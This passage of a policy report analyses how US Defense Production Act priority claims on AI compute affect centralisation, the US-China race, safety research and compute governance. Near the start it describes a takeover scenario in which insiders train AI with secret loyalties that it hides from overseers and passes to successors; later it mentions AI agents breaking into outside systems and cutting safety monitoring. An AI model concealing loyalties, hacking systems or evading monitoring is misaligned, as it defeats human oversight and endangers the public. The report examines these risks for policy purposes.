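At worst, a few people could use the project to seize control of the country. *AI 2027* describes one way, which it calls "secret loyalties". An executive and some security staff train the AI to serve them secretly while appearing to obey the company and the government. They then have it build successors with the same hidden loyalty, until these systems run much of the government and the armed forces. A president could instead insist on being at the top of the AI's chain of command. Others would notice this more easily, but they might find it no easier to stop.

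Engineers at rival companies are among the people best able to detect a secret loyalty, because they understand the technology and don't depend on the project for their jobs. A priority claim that closed their companies or brought them into the project would remove that check. Forethought's preliminary note *AGI and World Government* suggests that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice.

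A well-designed project could reduce these dangers. In the *AI 2027* ending, a committee of executives and officials, including the president, has to approve changes to the AI's goals, and all members can read one another's conversations with it. Forethought suggests limiting the project to training and testing the basic model. The project would then share versions almost as good as its best model with several companies, which would compete to sell them. But Forethought warns that the project could abandon such rules more easily than a company can ignore its competitors.

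Forethought judges centralisation "probably net bad", but is very uncertain. This judgement depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for a modest reduction in the chance of catastrophe. They would still have to show that a merger reduces that chance, which Forethought doubts because it expects competition with China to intensify.

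Priority claims are a poor way to create a single project, even for someone who wants one. Officials can issue a DPA order in days, but agreeing on who may command the resulting AI, and who can inspect it, would take far longer. Commerce's allocation rules don't cover control of the AI. A project created this way in an emergency would probably start work before anyone had settled the safeguards that Forethought considers most important.

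The same powers could also keep several AI projects going. Commerce could limit how much of a cloud company's capacity the leading developer uses, or reserve some for that developer's rivals. It would need a defence reason to do so, and the argument that competition improves safety would be a new one to use for this purpose.

### Would rivals see a claim as racing?

Foreign governments will react to what they think a priority claim is for. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the extreme case, in which the United States openly races to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They argue that the usual reason for racing is also a reason not to race.

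The argument for building ASI first is that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. If China and Russia believe this too, they would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack its data centres before it succeeds. If they can steal its research instead, the United States won't keep its lead. Katzke and Futerman add that only very rapid progress could produce such an advantage, and that it would leave little time to learn how to control the system.

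The paper describes the choice between racing and restraint as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to. In its example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Whether China does better by holding back depends on how likely it thinks the United States is to do the same. If China puts that probability at p, restraint is worth 10p points to it on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is better if p is above one in nine, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth only 3 points instead of 10, p would have to be above 50%.

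A priority claim could reduce China's estimate of p. With the original payoffs, China could become much more suspicious and still prefer restraint. With the lower payoff, a fall in its estimate from 60% to 40% would make it race. The argument for cooperation therefore depends heavily on how bad each government thinks a race would be. Katzke and Futerman chose their numbers only as an illustration.

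Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Any agreement would need a way to check that both sides were keeping it, and secret claims on compute could make those checks harder.

Most priority claims wouldn't look like a race for ASI. A rated order for 500 servers is routine defence purchasing, and Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race for ASI from an effort to keep a general lead in technology. But a DX rating for a programme whose stated purpose is "racing to and acquiring" AGI would be hard to interpret as anything other than a race. China would probably find a sudden claim on 30,000 commercial accelerators more ambiguous, since it could mean a new training run or preparation for war.

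Secrecy could make the misunderstanding worse. Foreign intelligence services might learn that a large American developer had lost a cluster without learning that the Pentagon wanted it for logistics. The administration could reduce this risk by announcing the size and purpose of a claim, but in a war it would have good reasons to keep both secret.

Nobody has seen how a nuclear-armed rival responds to a claim like this, so the evidence is thin. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about racing to advanced AI in which countries that had fallen behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game is limited evidence because players risk much less than real leaders do and its designers chose what the AI could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to become a war. Such a war could also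 stop the supply of the chips that governments were claiming priority over.

An international project might look less threatening than a national one. Forethought has discussed a coalition led by the United States and modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which many countries shared communications satellites. But if China weren't a member, it might not see much difference.

### What China's smaller stock of compute means

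The United States has 72% of AI compute and China has 10%, a gap equal to about 26 months of growth if compute doubles every nine months. If the US government took a fifth of American compute for work that did nothing to advance AI, the gap would shrink to 23 months. Because China has so little compute, the US government could make fairly large claims without the United States losing its lead in total compute.

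The gap in capability can be smaller than the gap in compute, because a developer can partly make up for a lack of compute with better algorithms. *AI 2027* gives DeepSeek's V3 model as an example, but predicts that compensating this way will become harder once AI systems do most of the research, since a country with fewer chips would then also have fewer researchers.

The comparison also changes if China puts all its compute into one project, because its 10% of the world total is about as much as a leading American company has. Dean projected in 2025 that China would keep roughly 12% through 2027 and move towards a single national effort. If China did this and the United States didn't, the largest Chinese project could have as much compute as the largest American one, which is probably the strongest compute-based argument for merging American projects.

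The case for an American merger is weaker if it would cause China to merge its projects too. Dean estimated that in late 2024 only about a fifth of the AI compute China used went to developing AGI. If that is still true, all of China's AGI projects together have about 2% of the world's compute, and a leading American developer has five times as much, at 10%. If both countries then merged everything they could, the American project might have 30% to 40% of the world's compute and the Chinese project 10%, a ratio of three or four to one. Both would train much larger models, and the relative American advantage in compute would shrink.

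These ratios are rough. China couldn't move all its chips to one project without shutting down useful services, and its mix of domestic and foreign chips would be awkward to use together. Still, the ratios support Forethought's suspicion that centralising might gain the United States little against China.

The United States could answer a Chinese merger by pooling more compute, but China is short of chips and can't quickly buy or make enough accelerators to match an American one. An American merger would therefore give China more reason to negotiate, but also to steal the model's weights, sabotage data centres or blockade Taiwan. In *AI 2027*, China seeks a mutual slowdown after OpenBrain's merger and considers going to war if it can't get one.

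Theft would take the least compute of these, since China could skip the training run. China would still need accelerators to run the stolen model, and with a seventh of America's compute, it could run far fewer copies than America could.

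## How priority claims affect compute for civilian safety research

A priority claim too small to change the balance between the United States and China could still matter to safety researchers, because they have so little compute. Companies, universities, nonprofits and public institutes all do civilian safety research, meaning work outside security agencies on making AI safe. A claim would affect each differently. A university that rents machines might have to pay more for them, while a team inside an AI company might lose its machines because managers would rather cut safety work than other projects.

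### Who does safety research, and on whose compute

AI companies almost certainly use more compute for safety research than anyone else, and Anthropic has published the best figure. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three measures for tracking AI development. The company plans to let outside evaluators check the numbers.

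The estimate covers one week at one company, and Anthropic decided what counted as safety. It also covers only research compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what serves customers, is smaller. But Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a leading model, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). So a team can do a good deal of safety work with a small share of the chips.

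Even 6% is a large amount of compute. In the third quarter of 2026, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. If half to three quarters of that went to research and development, and safety's share of research and development stayed at 6%, Anthropic spent $300 million to $450 million on safety compute that quarter.

Independent researchers have far less compute. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, set up a fund for them called the Alignment Project. OpenAI promised the fund $7.5 million in February 2026 (Business Today, 2026). At the September price of $3.28 an hour, that would rent about 260 H100s for a year. Anthropic spends the same amount on safety compute in about two days, by the estimate above.

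No one seems to have totaled the compute that universities, nonprofits and public institutes use for safety research. Governments and universities may own up to a fifth of the computing power in large AI supercomputers, but that figure covers every kind of research. Even the number of people working on AI safety is uncertain. The opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026) roughly estimates that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight.

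### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said it never received anything close to that.

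OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for extra GPUs in between. The company's leaders routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team still published an experiment in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one, but one source told Kahn that the shortage blocked its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after team leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Tech Brew cites a later *New Yorker* investigation that put the team's share of OpenAI's compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

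Most of these sources were anonymous, and some may have been angry with the company. But Leike also complained publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's questions. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later reaffirmed a pledge to give at least 20% of the company's compute to safety measures, according to The Decoder. It's unclear whether OpenAI kept this version of the pledge, but it could have done so even if Superalignment received very little, because safety work by any team would count.

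The original wording was also weak. One source told Kahn that nobody explained whether it meant 20% every year or 5% a year for four years. The wording also tied the amount to the compute OpenAI had in July 2023. Epoch AI finds that the company's spending on compute roughly triples each year. If its compute has grown at that rate since July 2023, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been less than 1% of its compute by July 2026.

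OpenAI's Superalignment team lost out to other teams in the competition for compute, even though the company was steadily buying more and no government had taken its chips. A government priority claim would make it harder for safety teams to compete for compute.

### Higher rents for groups that pay by the hour

Suppose the supply of rentable accelerators is fixed and a government takes 5% of it. The remaining customers must use 5% less between them, so the price rises until they do. The size of the rise depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which customers cut their use when the price goes up by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant e and the government takes a fraction r of the supply, the new price is the old price multiplied by:

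(1 − r)^(−1/e)

If r is 0.05 and e is 0.5, this equals 0.95^(−2), or 1.108, so the price rises by about 11%. The table gives the rise for other values.

| Elasticity of demand | Price rise if the government takes 5% | Price rise if it takes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 23% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 11% |
| 2 | 3% | 5% |

The elasticity of 0.5 is an assumption. Demand probably responds little to price over a few weeks, because a company with paying users can't simply turn off its model. Demand should respond more over a year, as customers switch to smaller models or make their code more efficient.

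An 11% rise would bring the price of an H100 from $3.28 an hour to about $3.63. A nonprofit with $500,000 to spend would get 138,000 hours instead of 152,000, a loss of almost 10%. That is nearly twice the 5% customers lose on average, because a company can raise its compute budget when prices go up but a group with a fixed grant can't.

H100 rental prices rose twice as much in the month before early September, without any known priority claim. If supply doubles every nine months, new chips would also replace the missing 5% in about three weeks, although demand is growing too.

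It is hard to know how many chips 5% represents, because most accelerators are on long contracts or used by their owners. Suppose a tenth of the world's 17.1 million H100-equivalents are available for short-term rental. A 5% claim would then take about 85,000 of them. With the same elasticity, a claim on 30,000 would raise the price by around 4%, or more if the rental market is smaller.

The government would push up rents just as much if it rented the same machines at the market price instead of using priority, because everyone else would still have to share the other 95%. Priority makes things worse for other renters only if it lets the government take machines it would otherwise have waited for or gone without. Rising rents are therefore an argument against heavy government demand in a shortage, whether or not the government uses compulsion.

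The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that getting large-scale compute often requires a long contract with a big cloud company, which most academics can't afford. To address this, it proposes that officials help develop spot and forward markets for compute, like those for commodities.

A forward contract would let a university fix next year's price for compute today. If the contract required the provider to deliver machines, a rated order could still delay them, and the provider would probably owe no damages. A contract that paid the university cash when rents rose would protect its budget better, but the university would still have to find machines.

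### Public machines shared with other users

Researchers who can't afford to rent compute often apply for time on a public machine. Britain's Isambard-AI, at the University of Bristol, has 5,444 H100s, which could supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year running continuously. In June 2025 the UK government (2025) invited research proposals for public compute in four priority areas: AI for defence and national security, fundamental AI research, biosciences, and materials discovery. Security projects can therefore win time on British public machines without the government using emergency powers.

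Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can also receive up to 1 million GPU-hours each on Isambard-AI, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*. Ten companies using the maximum award would take up about a fifth of the machine's capacity for a year.

A government's choice of research areas may be a bigger problem for safety researchers than competition from defence. The UK government's *AI open access call*, which had closed by late September 2026, lists materials science, nuclear fusion, medical research, engineering biology, quantum technologies and AI-driven scientific discovery, but not AI safety. A safety researcher might qualify under AI-driven scientific discovery, but would have to argue for it.

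This matters because the open-access call offers by far the largest awards. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists awards of 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours for projects of six or twelve months. The largest is enough to run 160 H100s continuously for a year. The more general Gateway route offers up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, enough to run four or five H100s continuously for that period.

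Isambard lists three routes for getting time from UKRI, the national research funder, and none is specifically for the UK AI Security Institute. Any priority the institute has on the machine would have to come from a separate arrangement. If a tenth of Isambard-AI were reserved for the institute, it would have about 540 H100s, roughly twice as many as OpenAI's whole donation to the Alignment Project could rent for a year.

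If the managers of a public supercomputer, such as one of the Energy Department's, moved computing time from civilian researchers to security users, outsiders might notice only that more civilian proposals were rejected.

### What companies cut when they lose capacity

An AI company that loses compute has to decide which work to slow down. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a simple model of this decision, in which a company uses 50% of its compute for making models more capable, 5% for safety research and 45% for serving customers. The split is illustrative, though 5% is not far from what Anthropic's figure would suggest.

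Suppose a company uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and the government takes a tenth of the company's total compute. If the company cuts everything equally, safety research falls to 4.5% of the original total. If it protects safety research completely, its other work loses 10.5% of its compute instead of 10%. Because safety research is so small, protecting it adds little to the cuts elsewhere, and even abolishing it would make up for only half of what the government took.

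Safety research may be denied compute even when it needs little. OpenAI's Superalignment team was small and made small requests, but managers still refused them. According to Kahn's sources, the team's position weakened after Sutskever lost influence at the company, because he was the only member with the standing to win arguments over compute.

OpenAI, by contrast, gave safety work priority in August 2026. Its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face the month before, and it suspected that an unreleased model, Astra, had dangerous hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training, followed by a move to more secure research systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, while many other jobs remained on hold.

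This is OpenAI's own account, and it concerns a shortage of secure systems rather than chips. OpenAI had also slowed down for safety reasons, so it would have been odd to put safety work last. A government claim, by contrast, would come from outside, while competitors carried on as normal. The two examples point in opposite directions, both come from the same company, and neither was caused by a government, so they provide little basis for saying that companies usually cut safety first.

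An AI company that lost compute to a government priority claim could postpone some of its other experiments before cutting safety research or delaying its next big model. Final training runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, according to Epoch AI. The rest went to work such as experiments and unreleased models.

Monitoring is probably more at risk than research. OpenAI now runs automated systems that watch for signs that its models are stealing data, breaking into networks or trying to defeat safeguards. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as running the monitored models. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company won't bill customers for this.

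Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute to run its models and 20 to monitor them, then loses a tenth of the total, leaving 108. To monitor its models as fully as before, it must cut their work to 90 units and use 18 for monitoring. It could instead keep running its models at 100 units by cutting monitoring to 8, which managers with a deadline would find tempting. OpenAI requires monitoring for certain training runs and tests of its more capable models, so it would have to break or rewrite its own rules to cut monitoring there.

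A claim could also help safety research if it mostly slowed research on making models more capable. In Gan's model, slower capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability. He assumes research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a 10% cut in compute for capability research would slow it by about 5%. The benefit would disappear if the government used the chips to build a more capable model of its own.

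Gan finds that safety work is worth more when it comes early, because what researchers learn can reduce the risk from every later model. If a safety team gets its accelerators three months late, it loses three months of machine time, and its research is also worth less unless the dangerous models are delayed too.

### Giving safety research priority

A government could use its powers to give safety research priority. The Defense Production Act defines national defence broadly, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could probably find that the definition covers a programme to test whether AI models can attack power grids. A government purchase of compute for that programme could then carry a DO rating. A university that wanted to study why chatbots flatter their users would have a much weaker case.

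An allocation order wouldn't easily help the university either. A set-aside would mainly benefit government programmes with rated orders, and a directive to serve safety researchers would still need a defence justification.

Buying the compute would be simpler. At $3.28 an hour, 1,000 H100s cost about $29 million a year. That is nearly four times OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project, but very little for a national government. With that money, a public institute could sign a long contract, which would usually protect its researchers better than renting by the hour.

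The United States could distribute such compute through an existing programme, the National AI Research Resource pilot. The National Science Foundation leads the pilot, which connects researchers with computing power, models and data from agencies and companies. In the 2025 Action Plan, the White House called for a permanent operation to run it. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the foundation launched a new AI research operations centre in September 2026.

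The centre's stated purpose is to widen access for researchers who develop AI, which could include safety researchers but gives them no priority. The foundation could reserve part of its capacity for them, as the UK government does for science. Otherwise, safety proposals would compete with everyone else's.

Gan lists several other proposals that would change how companies divide their own compute. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that companies carry out transparently.

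Gan asks whether the extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. If it comes from customers, they lose service immediately; if it comes from capability research, they wait longer for better models and for the chips that this research will free up once development is finished. In the model's baseline, taking compute from customers harms them less than taking it from capability research if they would eventually use more than 63.5% of the total. Gan also cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. With that much research to cut, he finds that taking compute from capability research would harm customers less.

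In the model, the benefits could be large. If customers give up 11.5% of the service they would have received over the 18 months it takes to develop very advanced AI, and the company does most of the extra safety work early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. These results depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and how much safety research helps, so they aren't forecasts of what a real policy would achieve.

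A rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research would need careful wording to protect that research from a priority claim. If a company must spend 5% of its compute on safety and the government takes a tenth of everything, the required amount also falls by a tenth. Requiring a fixed number of chips would protect safety research better in a shortage, but OpenAI's promise shows how quickly a fixed amount becomes a trivial share of a growing company's compute. A rule could require whichever is larger.

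Companies could also relabel ordinary research as safety work. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log every job and its GPU-hours, and publish how much compute goes to each purpose. In the paper's example, capability research falls from 66% to 20% of a company's compute, while 51% goes to customers. Dean and Larsen think a determined company could cheat a basic version of this system, but stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

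An error of 6% wouldn't hide a fall from 66% to 20%. But if the error is 6% of a company's total compute, it is larger than the entire safety share in Gan's example. Auditors could then confirm that a company had slowed its capability research but couldn't tell whether its safety research had grown or vanished.

### Research that needs access more than chips

More accelerators would help some safety researchers much more than others. OpenAI points out that certain alignment research needs both a leading model and a lot of compute, which makes it hard for independent researchers to do. A university with 1,000 extra H100s still couldn't retrain OpenAI's best model, because it doesn't have the weights.

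| Type of research | What it mainly needs | Likely effect of a claim on chips |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining a leading model to test a safety method | A large cluster and the model's weights | Long delays |
| Studying how a freely downloadable model works inside | A modest number of rented accelerators | Higher costs |
| Testing a company's released model | Permission and some of its serving capacity | Slower or more expensive answers |
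| Checking a company's internal safeguards | Access to its staff, records and unreleased models | Very little |

Downloadable models let academics do a lot of research without a company's permission, which is one reason the White House gave for supporting these models in its Action Plan. Researchers who study them are the most likely to be affected if renting compute becomes more expensive.

Outside evaluators are usually limited by access to a company's systems rather than by compute. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a secure site on its premises where they work. A priority claim on accelerators would hardly affect METR's ability to examine OpenAI's monitoring, and more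 chips wouldn't help METR do it.

Evaluators could also lose access to models for reasons other than a compute shortage. If a security agency took over part of a company's work and classified it, evaluators without clearances would have to leave, even if the company kept all its chips. Officials can also object to a company sharing a model, as the White House did with Anthropic's Mythos. A compute reserve for safety researchers wouldn't protect evaluators' access in either case, so it would need to come with a right to examine models.

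### Can classified safety research replace civilian work?

Security agencies have their own reasons to make AI safer. The White House's Action Plan warns that nobody fully understands why language models produce particular answers, which makes the models hard to trust when lives are at stake. It tells the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, to start a programme to understand AI systems, control them and make them harder to manipulate. Commerce's AI testing centre and the National Science Foundation would take part. Some of the compute that security agencies claim could therefore support useful safety research.

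Whether that makes up for lost civilian research depends on who can use the results. Suppose DARPA finds a reliable way to detect when a model is lying. If it publishes the method, every developer can use it, and it matters little that a defence agency paid for the chips. If it classifies the method, military systems become safer, but models used by hundreds of millions of people don't. Officials could share it with cleared engineers at a few American companies, but universities and foreign developers would have to discover it themselves.

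Secrecy does less harm when publication would be dangerous anyway. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might include instructions that no responsible civilian group would publish either. Security agencies also know more about weapons and attackers than most universities do, so they may do this work better.

Secrecy also makes mistakes in general methods harder to find. An outside team can rerun a published experiment and discover that the lie detector fails on a newer model. Inside an agency, the people who check the method may work for the same programme that depends on its success. The National Science Foundation's role in the DARPA programme is encouraging, since university researchers normally expect to publish. Unclassified work could also run on commercial or public machines, so DARPA would have less need to take accelerators from civilian researchers.

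## What priority claims do to compute governance

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to observe, direct or limit AI development. Like a priority claim, it depends on being able to deny others access to hardware. But a government with a priority claim wants compute for its own projects, which can conflict with its job of regulating everyone else's.

Sastry and colleagues name three other properties that make compute easier to govern than data or algorithms. It is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and operations. Its supply is concentrated, so a government needs only a handful of firms to cooperate.

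Control over compute can therefore let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence how chips are allocated between projects, and enforce rules against developers who break them. The paper's 19 authors disagree about which of these powers governments should use.

### Making AI developers report

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (October 2023) used the Defense Production Act to direct the Commerce Department to collect reports from developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and owners of very large computing clusters. Cluster owners had to disclose each site's location and total computing power. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected their models' weights, and the results of safety tests. The reporting threshold for models was 10²⁶ operations of training compute for most models and 10²³ for those trained on biological sequences.

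The order relied on the DPA's power to collect information, which is separate from its power to set priorities. The president may demand information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" if it is necessary or appropriate for administering the Act. Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. Its proposed rule, in the Federal Register (2024), would have required quarterly reports covering that quarter's work and plans for the next six months. A company that no longer met the criteria would have had to keep reporting until it had filed seven quarterly reports with no changes. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule took effect.

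Commerce justified the rule mainly as a way to secure supply. Weapons makers were building AI into aircraft and tanks, so the government needed to know how many companies could provide suitable models and whether those models were reliable and secure. Commerce also wanted to prepare the defence industry for enemies armed with AI, so it asked for test results on biological weapons, hacking and models that can copy themselves.

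In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told Congress that the DPA couldn't support these demands. He argued that the law exists to get defence goods made, whereas the order demanded confidential documents from companies that might have no government contract. He added that there was no emergency and that Congress hadn't authorised the new duties. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' record of the hearing, the subcommittee's chair agreed, citing the attorneys general of 20 states and calling the use of the DPA "quite frankly, illegal".

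Two of these objections are weak, because the information power covers "any person", not only contractors, and its text doesn't mention an emergency. The objection about purpose is stronger. A report on a cluster's size helps the government judge what industry could supply, but a test of whether a model can copy itself has much less to do with supply. A court might have struck down some of the questions and kept the rest.

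Priority claims could make it easier for an agency to defend asking a cloud company how many accelerators it has and who is using them, because an agency that plans to place a rated order has an obvious reason to ask. Officials would learn more as they placed more orders. The DPA's confidentiality rules would keep most of this information from the public, but Sastry and colleagues warn that a government file on every leading developer would attract spies.

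### What classified sites hide

When a security agency moves accelerators to a classified site, it may hide them from civilian regulators as well as the public. Sastry and colleagues note that military data centres may be especially sensitive to disclosure. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, doesn't apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private company provides them. It still covers systems that also have civilian uses.

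This exemption depends on how a system is used, but compute is easiest to measure per machine, and one cluster can do both exempt and non-exempt work. Suppose a cluster carries out 3×10²⁶ operations on one model in a quarter, and its operator attributes 2.5×10²⁶ of them to a classified contract. A regulator with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ would see only the remaining 0.5×10²⁶ and wouldn't ask for a report. To check the operator's claim, the regulator would need to see at least some of the classified work.

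Exempt sites still leave some trace because they need chips and power, which show up in purchase records and sometimes in satellite images. In the United States, congressional committees can also ask about them in private. But those committees oversee budgets and operations, and few of their members could judge whether a training run was safe.

### Buying chips to slow AI down

Sastry and colleagues describe a "compute reserve" that would use purchases to control the pace of AI. A government, or several together, would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices and sell or rent them out at a rate it considered safe. They suggest that the Defense Department could use its DPA priority to buy the chips. In one example, the reserve reviews the evidence every six months, decides that progress is too fast, and holds back half of the chips ordered in that period for at least another six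 months.

If developers' compute doubles every nine months, it would grow by 59% in six months. If the government held half the new chips in reserve, it would grow by only 29%, which would set developers back by about 2.7 months. At Nvidia's latest rate of sales, buying half its data centre products for two quarters would cost about $108 billion, three and a half times the Defense Department's total DPA budget request for 2027. The government could recover some of that by renting the chips out for less risky work, but the chips would lose value every month.

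The DPA probably doesn't allow such a reserve. An agency can't use a rating to get more than it needs, and buying a chip to keep it from OpenAI meets no defence need in the ordinary sense. Chilson argued against reporting rules on the grounds that the DPA is meant to secure supply. That argument is stronger against a reserve, because a reserve would restrict supply. Officials could answer that "national defense" includes critical infrastructure, which a dangerous model might attack. That would justify protecting the power grid, but limiting the number of chips every company can buy goes much further.

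*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about restrictions on AI in general. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect Congress to clearly authorize an agency before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think officials would need a new law to require approval for AI models, though emergency powers might be enough in a true emergency. Their view carries extra weight because they want dangerous AI restricted, and finding that existing law already allows this would have helped their case.

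A claim that slows development as a side effect is much safer legally. If the Defense Department really needs 30,000 accelerators, a developer that loses them will find it hard to prove that officials also hoped to delay its next model. But the length of the delay would then depend on the military's needs, not on how dangerous the model was. The military might also use the chips to build something equally dangerous.

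Redirecting compute is easier to justify than slowing it. Sastry and colleagues suggest giving protective technologies a head start over the risks they address, for instance by subsidising compute for cyberdefence. Where such work protects the power grid, a DO rating could probably cover it. A priority claim would then serve compute governance well, because the law and the safety work would have the same purpose.

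### When the regulator is also a customer

Sastry and colleagues propose several ways to enforce rules through compute. Cloud companies could refuse to rent a developer a large cluster until it submitted an audit. Chips could carry a digital licence that a regulator renews, and slow down or stop working if the licence lapsed. The riskiest training runs could require approval from several parties before the chips would start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. The licences and shared approval are speculative, and nobody has shown that they would resist a determined attacker.

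A government that depends on a developer has reason to enforce such rules leniently. Suppose a company skips a required safety test, and the penalty is losing its large clusters for three months. If the military is using that company's model in a war and expects the next version soon, defence officials will ask for an exception. No case of this is publicly known yet, but security agencies only recently began to rely on these models.

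The government can also be too harsh on a company to win better terms as a customer. In the Anthropic dispute, a federal judge found that officials had punished the company for criticising them. The Defense Secretary never carried out the DPA threat against Anthropic, so Lee and colleagues exaggerate when they call it probably the most expansive act of AI regulation in American history. They also note that the administration had promised to cut regulation.

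Military priority claims could weaken off switches on AI chips. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum says no company should be able to switch off AI that the military depends on, so the military would presumably demand chips that either don't need a remote licence or can override the requirement. If the Defense Department could also call up 30,000 commercial accelerators in an emergency, those chips would need an override from the start, and anyone who stole it could run them without a licence.

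Separating the two roles would help, but in the United States the Commerce Department holds parts of both. It runs the rated-order system, controls chip exports and houses CAISI, the government's AI testing centre. Defence officials who want chips and evaluators who want a delay could end up appealing to the same secretary.

A government customer can improve safety too. It can write safety tests into a contract in weeks, while a law may take years, and a supplier that wants the business will usually comply. This works only while the government is willing to go without the product, and a priority claim usually suggests that it is not willing.

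### Could AI companies agree to slow down together?

Competing companies that agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law. Section 708 of the DPA lets the government approve a "voluntary agreement" between companies, and anyone sued for carrying it out has an antitrust defence. The original section gave companies immunity for anything they did at the president's request under such an agreement (White & Case, 2020). The U.S. Code now grants only the immunity that the section specifically provides.

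The government has used the section several times recently. During the pandemic, President Trump authorised agreements to expand the production and distribution of medical supplies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Justice Department has approved an agreement for the nuclear fuel industry, which it monitors with the Energy Department and the Federal Trade Commission. On 11 June 2026, Trump invoked the section for munitions. Michael Cadenazzi, the Pentagon official responsible for the defence industry, said this would let suppliers discuss bottlenecks and "essentially collude" (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*).

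According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI joined Anthropic in September 2026 in pledging to slow development, and it paused training of its most capable models. Leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump later that month. Companies can easily abandon separate pledges when a rival speeds up, which is the main reason to want a joint one.

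A president could probably make the finding that section 708 requires, which is that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs" (U.S. Code, *Voluntary agreements and plans of action for preparedness programs*). That wouldn't be hard to argue after several companies' AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026. The attorney general must also find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Companies could support that finding by pointing out that each is afraid to slow down alone.

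The section's purpose is a harder problem, because its heading refers to "expansion of production capacity and supply". The agreements on medical goods, nuclear fuel and munitions were all meant to increase or secure supply, while an agreement to pace AI would restrict it. The heading also mentions "preparedness programs", which is broader, so the government could reasonably argue that the section covers a pacing agreement, though it would have no recent precedent. The government would still be in a better position than with an allocation order, because every company bound by the agreement would have chosen to join.

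Companies may not need the DPA for smaller steps, such as agreeing to share accident reports or use the same safety tests. Courts often allow competitors to set common standards if the benefits outweigh the harm to competition, so these agreements might already be lawful. Anthropic has asked regulators for guidance on this because legal uncertainty alone can stop companies from cooperating.

The military's role as a customer would complicate any pacing agreement. Defence officials might approve a cap on commercial training runs but insist on an exception for their own. Companies with defence contracts would then have a reason to do their most ambitious training under those contracts, while companies without them would still be bound by the cap.

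### New powers in Congress and at Commerce

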